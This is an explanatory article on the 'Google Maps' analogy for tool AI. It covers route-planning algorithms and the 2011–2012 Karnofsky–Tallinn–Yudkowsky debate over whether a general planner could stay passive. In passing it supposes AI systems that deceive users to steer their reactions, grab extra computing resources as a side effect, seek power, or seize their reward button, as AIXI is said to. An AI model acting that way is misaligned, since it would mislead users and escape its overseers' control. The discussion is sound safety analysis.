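# The Google Maps analogy for tool AI, and where it breaks down

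## How a route planner works, and how it entered the debate about AI risk

The Google Maps analogy is an argument about how safe a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could be. Google Maps finds routes better than its users do, but nobody thinks it wants them to arrive. It displays a route, which the user can follow, change or ignore. Proponents of the analogy conclude that software can plan better than people without wanting anything, and that programmers could build a far more general AI in the same way. Critics reply that a route planner is harmless because of features that a general planner would lack.

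Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the example into the debate. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (today the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that studied the danger from machines more intelligent than humans. On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky discussed his doubts by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued the argument by email until 24 June. The comparison with Google Maps first appears in an email of 15 May, in the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published afterwards. Three days later Karnofsky wrote a few lines of pseudocode for what both men by then called the "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Tallinn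 replied on 26 May that such a program would either fall well below human ability in some crucial respect or seem safe only because the two of them were picturing it in a narrow domain.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum LessWrong. People who mention the Google Maps analogy usually mean the passage in that essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, replied later that year that the short English description of a tool AI hid most of the difficulty of building one safely.

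The argument mattered for the institute's funding, because the essay explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it to donors. It also mattered for the institute's research. The institute expected a powerful AI to pursue some goal of its own, so it wanted to work out in advance which goal would be safe to give it. Karnofsky thought that work would hardly matter if the first such AI instead worked like a route planner. He and Tallinn never came close to agreeing on how likely this was. In his last long email, Tallinn listed what Karnofsky's position seemed to require: the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave the combination less than a 10 percent chance, and probably less than 1 percent. Karnofsky thought the summary was not quite fair but close enough.

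### Roads as a graph

A route planner works on a graph, which is a set of points with links between them, rather than on a picture of the map. In the simplest version, each junction is a point and each stretch of road between two junctions is a link. Each link has a number called its weight, which is usually the time a car needs to drive it. The planner has to find the route from start to destination whose links have the lowest total weight.

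*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) instead describes a graph in which each road segment is a point and each permitted turn from one segment to the next is a link. The whole graph has about 200 million points. The link costs are partly learned from routes that real users drove, because drivers consider things like distance, hills and safety as well as time. Picking the route with the shortest predicted time matched the driver's actual route exactly in 39 percent of trips worldwide, and using the learned costs raised that to 50 percent. All of the learning happens before a user requests a route, so the planner then only has to search the graph using the stored costs.

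### Dijkstra's algorithm and A*

Listing every route and comparing the totals is impractical on a real map, because the number of routes grows too quickly with the number of junctions. Edsger Dijkstra published the standard solution in 1959. His algorithm works outwards from the start. It keeps a list of junctions it has reached, each with the lowest total found so far, and repeatedly takes the junction with the lowest total off the list and follows the links that leave it. If a link gives a lower total for another junction, the algorithm updates that junction's total. Because adding a link never lowers a route's total, a junction's total is final once the algorithm has taken it off the list, and the search can stop when it takes off the destination.

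The method's weakness is that it searches in all directions. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) points out that the search examines every junction closer to the start than the destination is, including those in the opposite direction.

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published a remedy in 1968, the algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star"). It adds to the cost already incurred an estimate of the cost still to come. For a partial route *p*,

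*f*(*p*) = cost(*p*) + *h*(*p*),

where cost(*p*) is the cost of the links driven so far and *h*(*p*) is the estimate for the rest of the way. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest *f*. The estimate must be optimistic, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. For driving times, a simple optimistic estimate is the straight-line distance to the destination divided by the highest speed on any road.

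For example, someone wants to drive from Home to the Station, with three junctions, A, B and C, along the way. Six one-way links connect these places: Home to A takes 4 minutes, Home to B 2, B to A 1, A to Station 5, B to C 4, and C to Station 6. The optimistic estimates of the time remaining are 7 minutes from Home, 4 from A, 5 from B and 5 from C.

| Step | Partial route extended | New partial routes (minutes so far + estimate = *f*) |
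|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | Home–B: 2 + 5 = 7; Home–A: 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 2 | Home–B | Home–B–A: 3 + 4 = 7; Home–B–C: 6 + 5 = 11 |
| 3 | Home–B–A | Home–B–A–Station: 8 + 0 = 8 |
| 4 | none | Home–B–A–Station has the lowest *f* left, so the search returns it |

At the second step, the search finds a 3-minute way to A, so it drops the direct 4-minute link from Home. By the fourth step, the remaining candidates are the complete route, at 8 minutes, and the partial route to C, at 11. The search returns Home–B–A–Station and never follows the road out of C.

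The search can leave C unexplored because no route through C can take less than 11 minutes. Reaching C takes 6 minutes, and the estimate of 5 for the remainder is optimistic. (The real total is 12.) The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a general proof based on the same reasoning in its section *Informed (Heuristic) Search*. As long as the best route is unfinished, some piece of it is on the list, and with an optimistic estimate the *f* of that piece is at most the best route's travel time. A complete but worse route has an *f* equal to its own travel time, which is higher. The search therefore always selects the piece of the best route before the worse route, so the first complete route it selects is as fast as any. The proof also requires each junction to have a limited number of exits and each link to take more than some fixed minimum time, which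 is true of roads.

Dijkstra's algorithm gives the same answer on this map with slightly more work. It takes the junctions in order of their distance from Home: B at 2 minutes, A at 3, C at 6 and the Station at 8. So it does expand C, but the route it finds there takes 12 minutes, longer than the 8-minute route.

Theorists are still improving on Dijkstra's algorithm. With *n* junctions and *m* links, its best versions need a number of steps proportional to *m* + *n* log *n*, and the logarithm comes from sorting the junctions by distance. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids the full sort and needs on the order of *m* log<sup>2/3</sup> *n* steps. This is faster than Dijkstra's algorithm when each junction has only a few links, as on road maps. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path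 Algorithm* (2026) reduces the number of steps further for graphs whose links all run both ways. Navigation apps, however, get most of their speed from other techniques.

### Precomputation for continental maps

A* does little to speed up the search for the fastest route by real driving time. Motorways are so much faster than other roads that the straight-line estimate is far too optimistic nearly everywhere, and Bast and colleagues report little or no gain. Better estimates require computing some distances in advance. One technique stores the distances between every junction and a handful of landmarks near the edge of the map, and uses them to derive a tighter estimate.

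More preparation makes searches much faster. A technique called contraction hierarchies ranks all junctions by importance and then removes them from the graph one at a time, least important first. Wherever the fastest route between two neighbours ran through the removed junction, the program adds a shortcut link with the same total travel time. In the example, removing B adds a 3-minute shortcut from Home to A and a 6-minute shortcut from Home to C. A later search can go from Home to A in one step and expand the shortcut into Home–B–A at the end. The program searches forwards from the start and backwards from the destination, and both searches move only towards more important junctions. On a long trip, the search therefore leaves the side streets almost at once.

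Bast and colleagues measured routing times on a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. Dijkstra's algorithm took an average of 2.2 seconds per request and examined 9.3 million junctions. After five minutes of preparation, contraction hierarchies took 0.11 milliseconds and examined 280. Both methods find the optimal route. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) got similar results for North America in *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable*. On a map with 87 million junctions, Dijkstra's algorithm took 7.2 seconds and contraction hierarchies took about 0.09 milliseconds, after 23 seconds of preparation on a parallel machine. They name Google Maps as a user of the technique, and Google's account of its routing includes it. Storing every possible answer in advance would be even faster, but for Western Europe alone the table would need more than a petabyte of memory.

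Traffic complicates this, because a jam changes the travel times the shortcuts are based on. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) explains how current systems handle this by splitting the preparation into two phases. The first phase depends only on which roads connect to which, so it seldom has to run, because new roads are rare. The second calculates the shortcuts' travel times from the latest travel times on each road, and it is fast enough to repeat often.

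### The parts of a planner

The drive to the Station illustrates the terms used to describe planners in general. The *plan space* is the set of all plans that a planner can output. For this map, it has three members: Home–A–Station, Home–B–A–Station and Home–B–C–Station. The *world model* is the planner's internal representation of the world, which it uses to predict what each plan would lead to. In this example, it consists only of the six links and their times. The *objective* is the quantity by which the planner ranks plans, here the total driving time. People also call it a cost when lower is better, as with time.

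*Search* is the procedure that finds high-ranking plans without examining every one, as A* did when it skipped C. It takes place entirely inside the model. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* likewise describes planning as a search through a representation of the world for a sequence of actions, completed before anyone acts. The last component is the *executor*, the person or system that carries out the plan. For a route planner, that is the driver.

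The objective can differ from what the driver wants, even in a system this simple. According to the same textbook, navigation apps prompt users for a destination and perhaps whether to avoid tolls, but not usually for what to minimise, and someone may want a scenic road or one well away from a relative's house. Drivers also depart from the plan when they miss turns, stop for lunch or find roads closed.

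A *route planner* is software that takes a start and a destination and returns a good route. This definition covers the routing part of Google Maps but leaves out much of what the app now does. Karnofsky's example was the simpler 2011 version. Jacobs's *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"* describes a feature, built on Google's language model Gemini, that suggests restaurants in response to a conversational request and completes a reservation with one tap from the user. Steele's *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (2026) reports that an update of 16 November 2026 added trip itineraries and appointment booking. Diaz's *If you're planning a holiday trip, Google Maps wants to help* (2026) mentions "agentic capabilities".

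Karnofsky uses *general planner* to mean a system that can plan for almost any goal its user states, in any domain. He distinguishes a *tool*, which works out the best action and displays it to a person, from an *agent*, which also carries the action out. The Google Maps AGI is a general planner that works as a tool, so it only reports its best plan. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. In 2011 Karnofsky classed the Google Maps AGI as an oracle, but by 2012 he distinguished the two because writers on AI risk tended to picture an oracle as an agent locked in a box, with its own goals that its keepers had to hold in check.

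Whether a general planner could be as harmless as a route planner depends on whether it could share several of the route planner's features. A route planner has a narrow plan space. A continent has an enormous number of routes, but each is a string of connected roads, and no request will make the planner output a bank transfer or a persuasive letter. Its world model is fixed, apart from traffic data supplied from outside, and does not include the user. The search uses the data it is given and does not choose what to learn next.

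Its search is weak in the sense that it works only on a graph that people have built for it. By adding up numbers on that graph, the algorithm can find the provably best route across Europe in a tenth of a millisecond, but without such a graph it can do nothing. The fourth feature is the executor, a human who sees the route before driving it and can turn off at any junction.

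## What it means to say that a route planner does not want its user to arrive

Karnofsky wrote in June 2011, in emails that he and Tallinn published, that Google Maps "has no desire, ability or possibility of driving your car". In his 2012 essay he went further and called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. Yet people readily say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, and an app that recalculates the route after every wrong turn can seem just as determined. Whether Karnofsky was right depends on what it means to want something.

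### Three senses of wanting

In the weakest sense, a program wants something if it has a quantity to minimise or maximise, as a route planner does. In the example of the drive to the Station, A* returned the 8-minute route because no other route had a lower total. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no single parameter it is trying to maximise, which fits poorly with his own description of software that scores routes and displays the best one. He was speaking of the whole package, including the map display, and probably meant that no one number governs everything it does.

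Wanting an outcome can also mean steering towards it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable behaviour that consistently steers outcomes towards a target despite obstacles. By this definition, a chess program has agency if it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, whether or not it cares about winning.

In the everyday sense, to want something is to desire it or feel a preference for it, as a passenger wishes to be home by seven. A route planner's workings give no reason to suspect such a feeling, since the whole search for the Station fits in a table of four rows. But whether the planner has feelings matters little for safety; the important question is whether it steers. A chess program without feelings still beats its opponent, so a proponent of the analogy can't show that software is harmless just by showing that it feels nothing.

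In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses a stricter version of steering to examine whether AI systems might seek power over people. He says a system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A program that only generates plans does not qualify either, unless it does so in order to select outputs that promote its objectives. Even a system that can only answer questions may therefore count as an agent. To judge whether a system that displays plans instead of acting on them is harmless, one also has to know how it chooses what to display.

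### What the objective ranks

A route planner adds up the driving times along candidate routes in its graph and chooses the route with the lowest total. A route must end at the Station to be a candidate, so arrival cannot make one candidate better than another. The planner never compares a world in which the driver arrives with one in which the driver stays at home.

A route planner looks for the route that takes the fewest minutes to drive. If it wanted to reduce driving time in the real world, it would try to keep its users at home, because a cancelled trip involves no driving.

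The formal version in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* has the same structure. The reward for moving from one road segment to the next is zero or negative, which is a cost with a minus sign, and the reward for a forbidden turn is minus infinity. The destination is a state with zero reward that the route cannot leave, so the costs stop there. A new destination changes only that state. If we say that the program prefers the destination because the costs end there, that preference is satisfied when the calculated route reaches an entry in a table of road segments, before the driver has set off.

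Suppose the driver gives up at B and goes home. The total of 8 minutes is still correct for the route. The driver's failure to reach the Station does not worsen any score the planner computes later.

This explains why the planner does not resist when the user closes it. To resist, it would need some calculation that came out better with the app open than with it closed, and it would need an option that kept the app open. It has neither. Lying would take similar equipment. An app could keep a doubtful driver going by displaying 5 minutes instead of 8, but only if something in it compared the two displays by what the driver would do next. The planner simply displays the total from the search. And when nobody has entered a destination, there are no routes to rank. (An app may still send unrequested alerts about traffic on the way to work, because a programmer wrote a rule that triggers them.)

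A route planner can still mislead people by being wrong. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a case in Nottingham, England, where Google Maps sent drivers on a longer detour down a narrow street. Google's data marked a road there as private property because it had a large gate, but the gate was almost never closed. That error fully explains the detour, so there is no need to suppose that the planner was trying to deceive anyone.

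### Rerouting after a missed turn

The best evidence that a route planner does steer is that it reroutes when the driver makes a mistake. If the driver misses the turn to A and carries on to C, the app almost immediately displays a new route to the Station. It has kept its target despite an obstacle, which is what *The AI Risk Spectrum* requires of an agent.

The phone supplies the car's position, and when the app detects that the car is off the route, it searches again from C to the destination the driver typed in. One link leaves C, and it takes 6 minutes, so the app displays a 6-minute route. It would show the same route to a stranger who opened the app at C and entered that destination. The drive will now take 12 minutes instead of 8, but the new search doesn't account for the delay or for whether the driver followed the earlier directions. The app runs a new search each time the driver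 misses a turn.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a condition for when talk of wants is justified. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food is justified because it unites them. Rerouting fails this condition because one rule, to search again whenever the car is off the route, covers every instance. Saying that the planner wants the driver to arrive explains nothing more, and it suggests behaviour that never appears. A system with that want would have other methods to try when rerouting failed, such as telling the driver about a made-up deadline.

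A driver with a navigation app usually arrives despite traffic jams, closed roads and wrong turns, so the driver and the app together fit the definition of an agent. But the driver supplies the persistence. If the phone dies, the driver asks for directions at a petrol station. The app keeps recalculating the route if the driver loses interest in the trip, but no one travels to the destination, and the recalculating stops when someone switches the app off.

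If machinery that follows every route replaces the driver, the combined system steers without a person. Karnofsky considered this in May 2011 and thought that connecting a car to Google Maps was not easy and would not tempt any reasonable person. Self-driving cars have since made that remark outdated. Carlsmith counts various self-driving cars as agentic planners, although his understanding is that their long-range planning resembles that of Google Maps and relies on "a fairly impoverished model of the world". Such a car could use the same route search as a phone, but the machinery around the search makes the car an agent.

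### Goals that an observer can always supply

Karnofsky conceded that one could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, "as to any set of actions". A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Fitting one is trivially easy. Let *h*\* be the complete record of what some system did, and define

*u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and *u*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

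The system maximises the utility function *u*, but so does a parked car if we set *h*\* to the car's behaviour instead. An observer can write such a function for any behaviour, but only after seeing it, so the function can't be used to predict what the system will do next.

In an online discussion, a reader of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* suggested a less empty goal for Google Maps, which is to arrange the pixels on the user's screen so that they represent the shortest route. The program would be hugely indifferent between states of the world that leave those pixels alone. This description suits the program's normal work, but it fits less well when something gets in the way. If the user switches the screen off, the program does not try to find another one. Even if we accept the description, the program has fully met its goal once it has drawn the route. Another participant pointed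 out that if everything has goals and goals are dangerous, then everything is dangerous, which is false. The danger has to come from pursuing a goal adaptively, by changing methods when one fails.

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) offers a way to tell when it is useful to attribute goals to a thing. It distinguishes three strategies for predicting what the thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, one ascribes goals and information to it and predicts that it will do what is most reasonable given them. The best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent did best by working out the strongest move and expecting the machine to play it. Dennett added that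 this strategy does not require the computer to really have beliefs and desires.

The strategy can also succeed without being useful. In *True Believers*, Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. But everyone knew that already, so ascribing the belief and desire adds no predictive power. Dennett holds that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

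Users can predict fairly well what Google Maps will show by assuming that it wants the fastest route and knows about the jam on the ring road, and few users have a better method. If it also wanted them to arrive, we might expect it to object when they close the app, or to exaggerate how near the destination is, but it does neither. The claim that a route planner does not want its user to arrive can therefore be tested by observation, without first settling what real wanting is.

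For safety, though, a good record of prediction is not enough, because the worrying cases are unfamiliar ones, where a pattern that has held in ordinary use may fail. A programmer can also check a route planner's code to confirm that no step ranks outcomes by whether the user arrives. When nobody understands how a system works, the record is the only evidence available.

### Parts that maximise something

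In an email of 17 May 2011, Tallinn recalled two reasons why it is hard to define a class of AI systems that maximise nothing. A system may have an implicit goal, as when an oracle maximises the probability that its answer is true, and nearly every AI system contains sub-functions that explicitly aim to "maximize X". He thought that a safe optimiser would therefore have to settle for good enough results, in each of its parts as well as overall, and limit its interactions with its environment. Karnofsky replied that people connected with the institute had often made this argument to him, but never in a way that made sense except for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

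Tallinn's point about sub-functions is true of route planners. At every step, A* picks the partial route with the lowest *f*, not just one that is good enough. This does no harm because the only options are partial routes on a list. The step can pick Home–B over Home–A but can do nothing else, so minimising harder would only produce a faster route.

In the same email, Tallinn suggested asking designers of seemingly safe oracles what their oracle would do if given a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a central problem in computer science. He assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which it had the answer, and that it would have powerful subsystems working towards that future. He wanted to know what mechanism would rule out harmful side effects. For a route planner, a hard request is a long trip, and Dijkstra's algorithm handles it by examining millions of junctions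 while the user waits a couple of seconds. The algorithm searches only the links in its graph, and getting hold of a second computer is not one of them. Karnofsky replied only that the question sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe, which left open what the mechanism would be in a general planner.

### Where the objective comes from

If engineers write the formula for scoring routes by hand, people are unlikely to say that the planner has preferences of its own. Google's earlier baseline used such a formula, which added manually tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted driving time. The case is less clear when the formula is learned from people's routes, since one might think the planner takes on their wants too.

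The technique is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. The inverse problem starts from behaviour and looks for rewards that would account for it. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* states it as

min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>θ</sub> [*J*(π<sub>E</sub>, *r*<sub>θ</sub>) − *J*(π, *r*<sub>θ</sub>)],

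where π<sub>E</sub> is how drivers behaved, π is the program's imitation of them, *r*<sub>θ</sub> is a reward function with adjustable numbers θ, and *J* is the average total reward of a trip. The bracket measures how much better the drivers' routes score than the program's. In each round of training, the program works out which roads the current rewards would send people down and compares them with the roads people took. It then adjusts θ to favour roads that drivers used more than expected, at the expense of roads that they used less.

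Many different reward functions can produce the same routes, so the problem has no unique solution until the researchers add constraints. This is a milder form of the freedom that made *u* worthless. The learned rewards are still useful because they predict trips outside the training data. The researchers split two weeks of routes by date, training on 110 million and testing on 10 million others.

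Modelling how drivers choose among all possible routes takes a lot of computation at this scale. The team's algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, models those choices only for the stretch just ahead, where it assumes that drivers usually but not always pick the better option. Beyond that horizon, it assumes that they take the best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly. With a horizon of ten steps, the algorithm produced the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than a standard method that models the whole trip probabilistically. The final model had 360 million parameters, most of them corrections for individual links in the road graph, and training it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

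The hand-tuned costs had matched the driver's exact route in 43 percent of car trips worldwide. Barnes reports that the learned costs improved the match rate by a relative 15.9 percent for cars and 24.1 percent for mopeds and other two-wheelers. In Nottingham, drivers kept using the road with the gate without trouble, so training gave that road a large positive reward, and the detour stopped being the best route.

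These numbers are an imperfect guide to what drivers prefer. The researchers acknowledge that the model learns some rewards that don't reflect users' preferences, because the recorded routes are noisy. The trips also come from people who had navigation switched on. Some of them presumably drove a route because Google Maps had suggested it, in which case a match partly measures whether drivers followed the app's suggestions.

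Still, these preferences belong to the drivers. The planner was trained to match their choices, but training ends before anyone requests a route, and nothing pursues that target during a trip. If a driver ignores the suggested route, the trip may end up in a future training set, but no calculation made during the trip treats the deviation as a failure.

### Whether the company's aims are the planner's aims

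Google, which built the planner, also has aims. James Williams, who used to work there, argues that people should ask what goals the designers of their technologies have for them, meaning the metrics on the dashboards in product design meetings. These mostly measure "engagement", such as time spent or pages viewed, and nobody has such goals for themselves. In *The Faulty GPS*, Williams (2018) imagines a satnav that takes its owner a few streets from the destination on the second trip, across town on the third, and eventually to a different city. He writes that anyone would return it to the shop, yet people put up with the equivalent from products that guide their attention.

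A company can get the route it wants much less conspicuously than that. Suppose a shop on the direct road from Home to A pays a navigation firm to subtract 2 minutes from that link's travel time in the planner. Home–A–Station takes 9 minutes, but the planner now counts it as 7, so it returns that route instead of Home–B–A–Station, which takes 8. The driver passes the shop, loses a minute and probably never notices.

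Someone has manipulated the driver, but the search still returns the string of links with the lowest total weight, and no part of it is about shops or sales. The firm wants the sales, and it gets them by editing the weights. It could also steer drivers for months by testing versions of the app on live users and keeping whichever sells more. That would be steering in the full sense, with people adapting the app through their tests. Karnofsky's assurance that Google Maps has no reason to trick its user is therefore true of the planner and does not cover its owner. The difference may not matter to a driver, but it matters to the argument about AI because the remedies differ. Legal action or competition could deal with a dishonest owner, but neither would stop a planner that misled people on its own account.

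### From routes to outcomes

A route planner's objective ranks only routes, which is why the planner does not want its user to arrive. Being software does not explain this, since AlphaGo is also software and steers every game it plays towards a win. So Google Maps does not show that planners in general want nothing. A proponent of the analogy has to show that a general planner's objective would be limited in the same way.

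The claim that a planner does not want its user to arrive is harder to apply to Karnofsky's own sketch of the Google Maps AGI than the name suggests. His pseudocode predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores those outcomes, rather than strings of links, with a utility function built from the user's request, and reports the action with the highest score. It has to work this way because most goals are not places on a map. One request he used as an example in 2011 was to "become powerful", and a program cannot rank plans for that without representing what the world would be like after each of them.

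Ranking outcomes does not by itself lead a program to deceive its user. The pseudocode sketch scores each action by what would happen if someone carried it out, then reports the highest-scoring action regardless of what the user may do with the report. Scoring possible reports by their effects, including the user's reaction, would create an incentive to deceive. A route planner cannot do this because its graph does not contain reports or users. A general planner could take both into account, and in the pseudocode this depends entirely on the function that makes the predictions. Tallinn named that function when Karnofsky asked which one worried him.

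## The case that a general planner could be the same kind of tool

Karnofsky thought that a program could rank outcomes in the real world and still be as passive as a route planner, so long as its programmers left out the instruction to act. In his 2012 essay, he compared two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well.

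Suppose *P* is the user's savings and *D* holds the household accounts. The calculation might show that selling the car would save the most money. An agent would sell the car, while a tool would display the suggestion, perhaps with the second-best option, moving to a smaller flat.

Karnofsky considered it a category error to say that the tool wants the user to save money, and he saw no reason to expect its summary to be deceptive. The program calculates what would maximise savings and then describes the calculation, but neither step instructs it to maximise savings. Like the route planner, it does not compare possible displays by their effect on the user. The argument assumes that a fixed procedure writes the summary. If programmers tuned the summaries to make users follow the advice more often, they would create an incentive to mislead.

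Programmers can build the tool version whenever the calculation is separate from acting on the result, which Karnofsky believed was true of most or all modern software. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It could display its top candidate answers and their scores instead of speaking one. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering several actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, programmers could stop any intelligent program after the scoring and print the list.

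### The pseudocode, line by line

The pseudocode that Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed in May 2011 applies the tool instructions to a general planner. For example, suppose a mayor asks how to shorten the average commute in her town, and the program has only three actions to compare.

| Step in the program | What Karnofsky assumed | The mayor's request |
|---|---|---|
| Build a utility function from the request | The program understands what the speaker wants as well as a person would | Shorter average commutes score higher |
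| Go through all possible actions | The list is fixed | Widen the ring road, add buses, or charge drivers at rush hour |
| Predict each action's outcome | The program turns data into predictions as well as people do, but on better hardware and with more data than anyone could process | Average commutes of 31, 28 and 26 minutes |
| Keep the action if it beats the best so far | This is a simple comparison | Buses overtake the ring road, then the charge overtakes buses |
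| Report the leading action | An interface like that of Google Maps breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions | Where and how much to charge, with expected commutes after one year and after five |

In symbols, the program reports

*a*\* = argmax<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> *U*(*F*(*a*, *D*)),

which is the action *a* on the list *A* whose predicted outcome has the highest utility. *F* is the prediction function, *D* is the data, which stays fixed, and *U* is the utility function built from the request. If the mayor refuses to charge drivers, she can add that as a constraint and the program will suggest buses, much as Google Maps finds another route for a driver who wants to use a particular road.

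Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do something beyond the abilities of the people and computers of his day. He hoped it could be developed the way computer arithmetic was. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic almost as soon as people worked out how to program them to do it, and no computer had to rewrite its own code. He expected researchers to work out how humans turn data into predictions and then run the same method on a machine, which would have fewer distractions.

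Tallinn worried that such a function would have side effects, such as taking over more computing resources to reach its answer. He wrote that because he and Karnofsky had defined the program as a full AGI, the prediction function was "a rug" for hiding every potential problem. Karnofsky replied that anyone who compares courses of action has to estimate their consequences without performing them, and that human prediction is safe in this sense. The program would use a formula to make a prediction from digital representations of the action and the data. Computers already evaluate complex formulas all the time, and he did not see how this one would interfere in the world. This reply shows that predicting need not involve acting, but it does not fully answer Tallinn, because Karnofsky assumed the predictor already existed, and its safety could depend on how someone built it.

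### What ordinary software suggests about advanced AI

In June 2011, Karnofsky told Tallinn that nearly all existing software fits the same description as the Google Maps AGI. He said such software makes predictions and suggestions for a human partner and provides ways to examine them. It takes no action until people connect it to something that acts, which they do only when they are very confident that this is safe. He concluded that AGI would probably work this way too, and that anyone who expected otherwise should explain why.

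The only explanation Karnofsky had heard was that an AGI might arise by rewriting its own source code, which would be unstable and unpredictable. He thought the tool would come first. A program that could improve its own general powers of prediction, without human help or slow experiments in the real world, would probably already be intelligent enough to use as a Google Maps AGI. He also doubted that a program that intelligent could necessarily improve itself, because evolution had developed human prediction through millions of years of trial and error, which a computer could not repeat. Tallinn answered that evolution had selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking, and had probably left plenty of easy improvements to make. In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky added that programmers could let a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving them with a better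 tool.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, disputed the premise about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and factory robots move without waiting for human approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that interacts with them, so they overestimate how common it is. Yudkowsky argued that in most cases, human advice takes too much time or effort to get, or adds too little.

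These examples are consistent with the claim that programmers can separate calculation from action. A trading program could print its orders instead of placing them, but nobody would want it, because prices would change before anyone had read them. Karnofsky claimed both that a tool AGI is possible and that the first AGI will be one. Ordinary software is therefore better evidence for his first claim than for his second. Even Google Maps now completes restaurant reservations, though the user still has to tap first.

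Karnofsky accepted that some paths to AGI might rule out a tool version, such as emulating a human mind and enhancing it without understanding how it worked. But he pointed out that such a path would also defeat the institute's plan, because nobody could design a safe utility function for a system they didn't understand. He asked the institute's supporters to name a path on which programmers could design the utility function by hand but could not replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report.

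### Running AIXI in tool mode

Karnofsky made his proposal more precise in a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, using AIXI as his example. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It predicts its future observations by weighing a vast range of programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky had praised Hutter for defining AIXI so exactly that Hutter came to see it would kill its users and seize its reward button. Karnofsky asked what would happen if someone found an efficient approximation of AIXI and ran it as a tool.

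The program would compute AIXI's best policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, and print it in human-readable form. It would also answer questions about the policy's effects, using AIXI's probabilities. Fixed algorithms would print the policy and answer the questions, so no utility function would influence what users saw. The program would have no code for carrying out the policy.

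The users would study the policy and ask about its effects. If it looked destructive, they would adjust the program, for instance by changing the utility function, and run it again. When a policy looked safe and desirable, they would carry it out by some means other than AIXI. They would repeat this until confident that the program reliably produced safe policies, and only then consider automating more of the process.

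Karnofsky preferred this to proving safety in advance because it would let people learn from experiments. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI with what it believed was a safe utility function, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90 percent. He quoted a LessWrong comment in which Wei Dai noted that cryptographers, despite decades of practice at proving their systems secure, still make mistakes in the proofs or in the definitions of security they rely on. Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the danger, because the programmers might correctly implement values that turned out to be catastrophic, or the AGI's world model might contain a flaw that emerged only after the AGI had substantially changed its environment. He thought complex plans usually fail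 unless people can try them and adjust.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He thought a self-modifying AI might work if its designers had proved that its goals would stay stable, but would certainly end in disaster if they had proved nothing. He also argued that AIXI did not fit Karnofsky's proposal. Its objective can refer only to its own sensory data, so the mayor could not ask it to shorten commutes in the actual town. It has no fixed way of representing the world, and its plans are only motor commands, so an algorithm that printed them would produce nothing a person could understand.

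Karnofsky answered that he was using AIXI for clarity and did not consider it a promising design. He thought ordinary programmers had repeatedly overcome similar problems. He couldn't have made sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map showed him what the program predicted and roughly why. Yudkowsky mentioned the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to improve film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for finding this out, but he had not looked into it.

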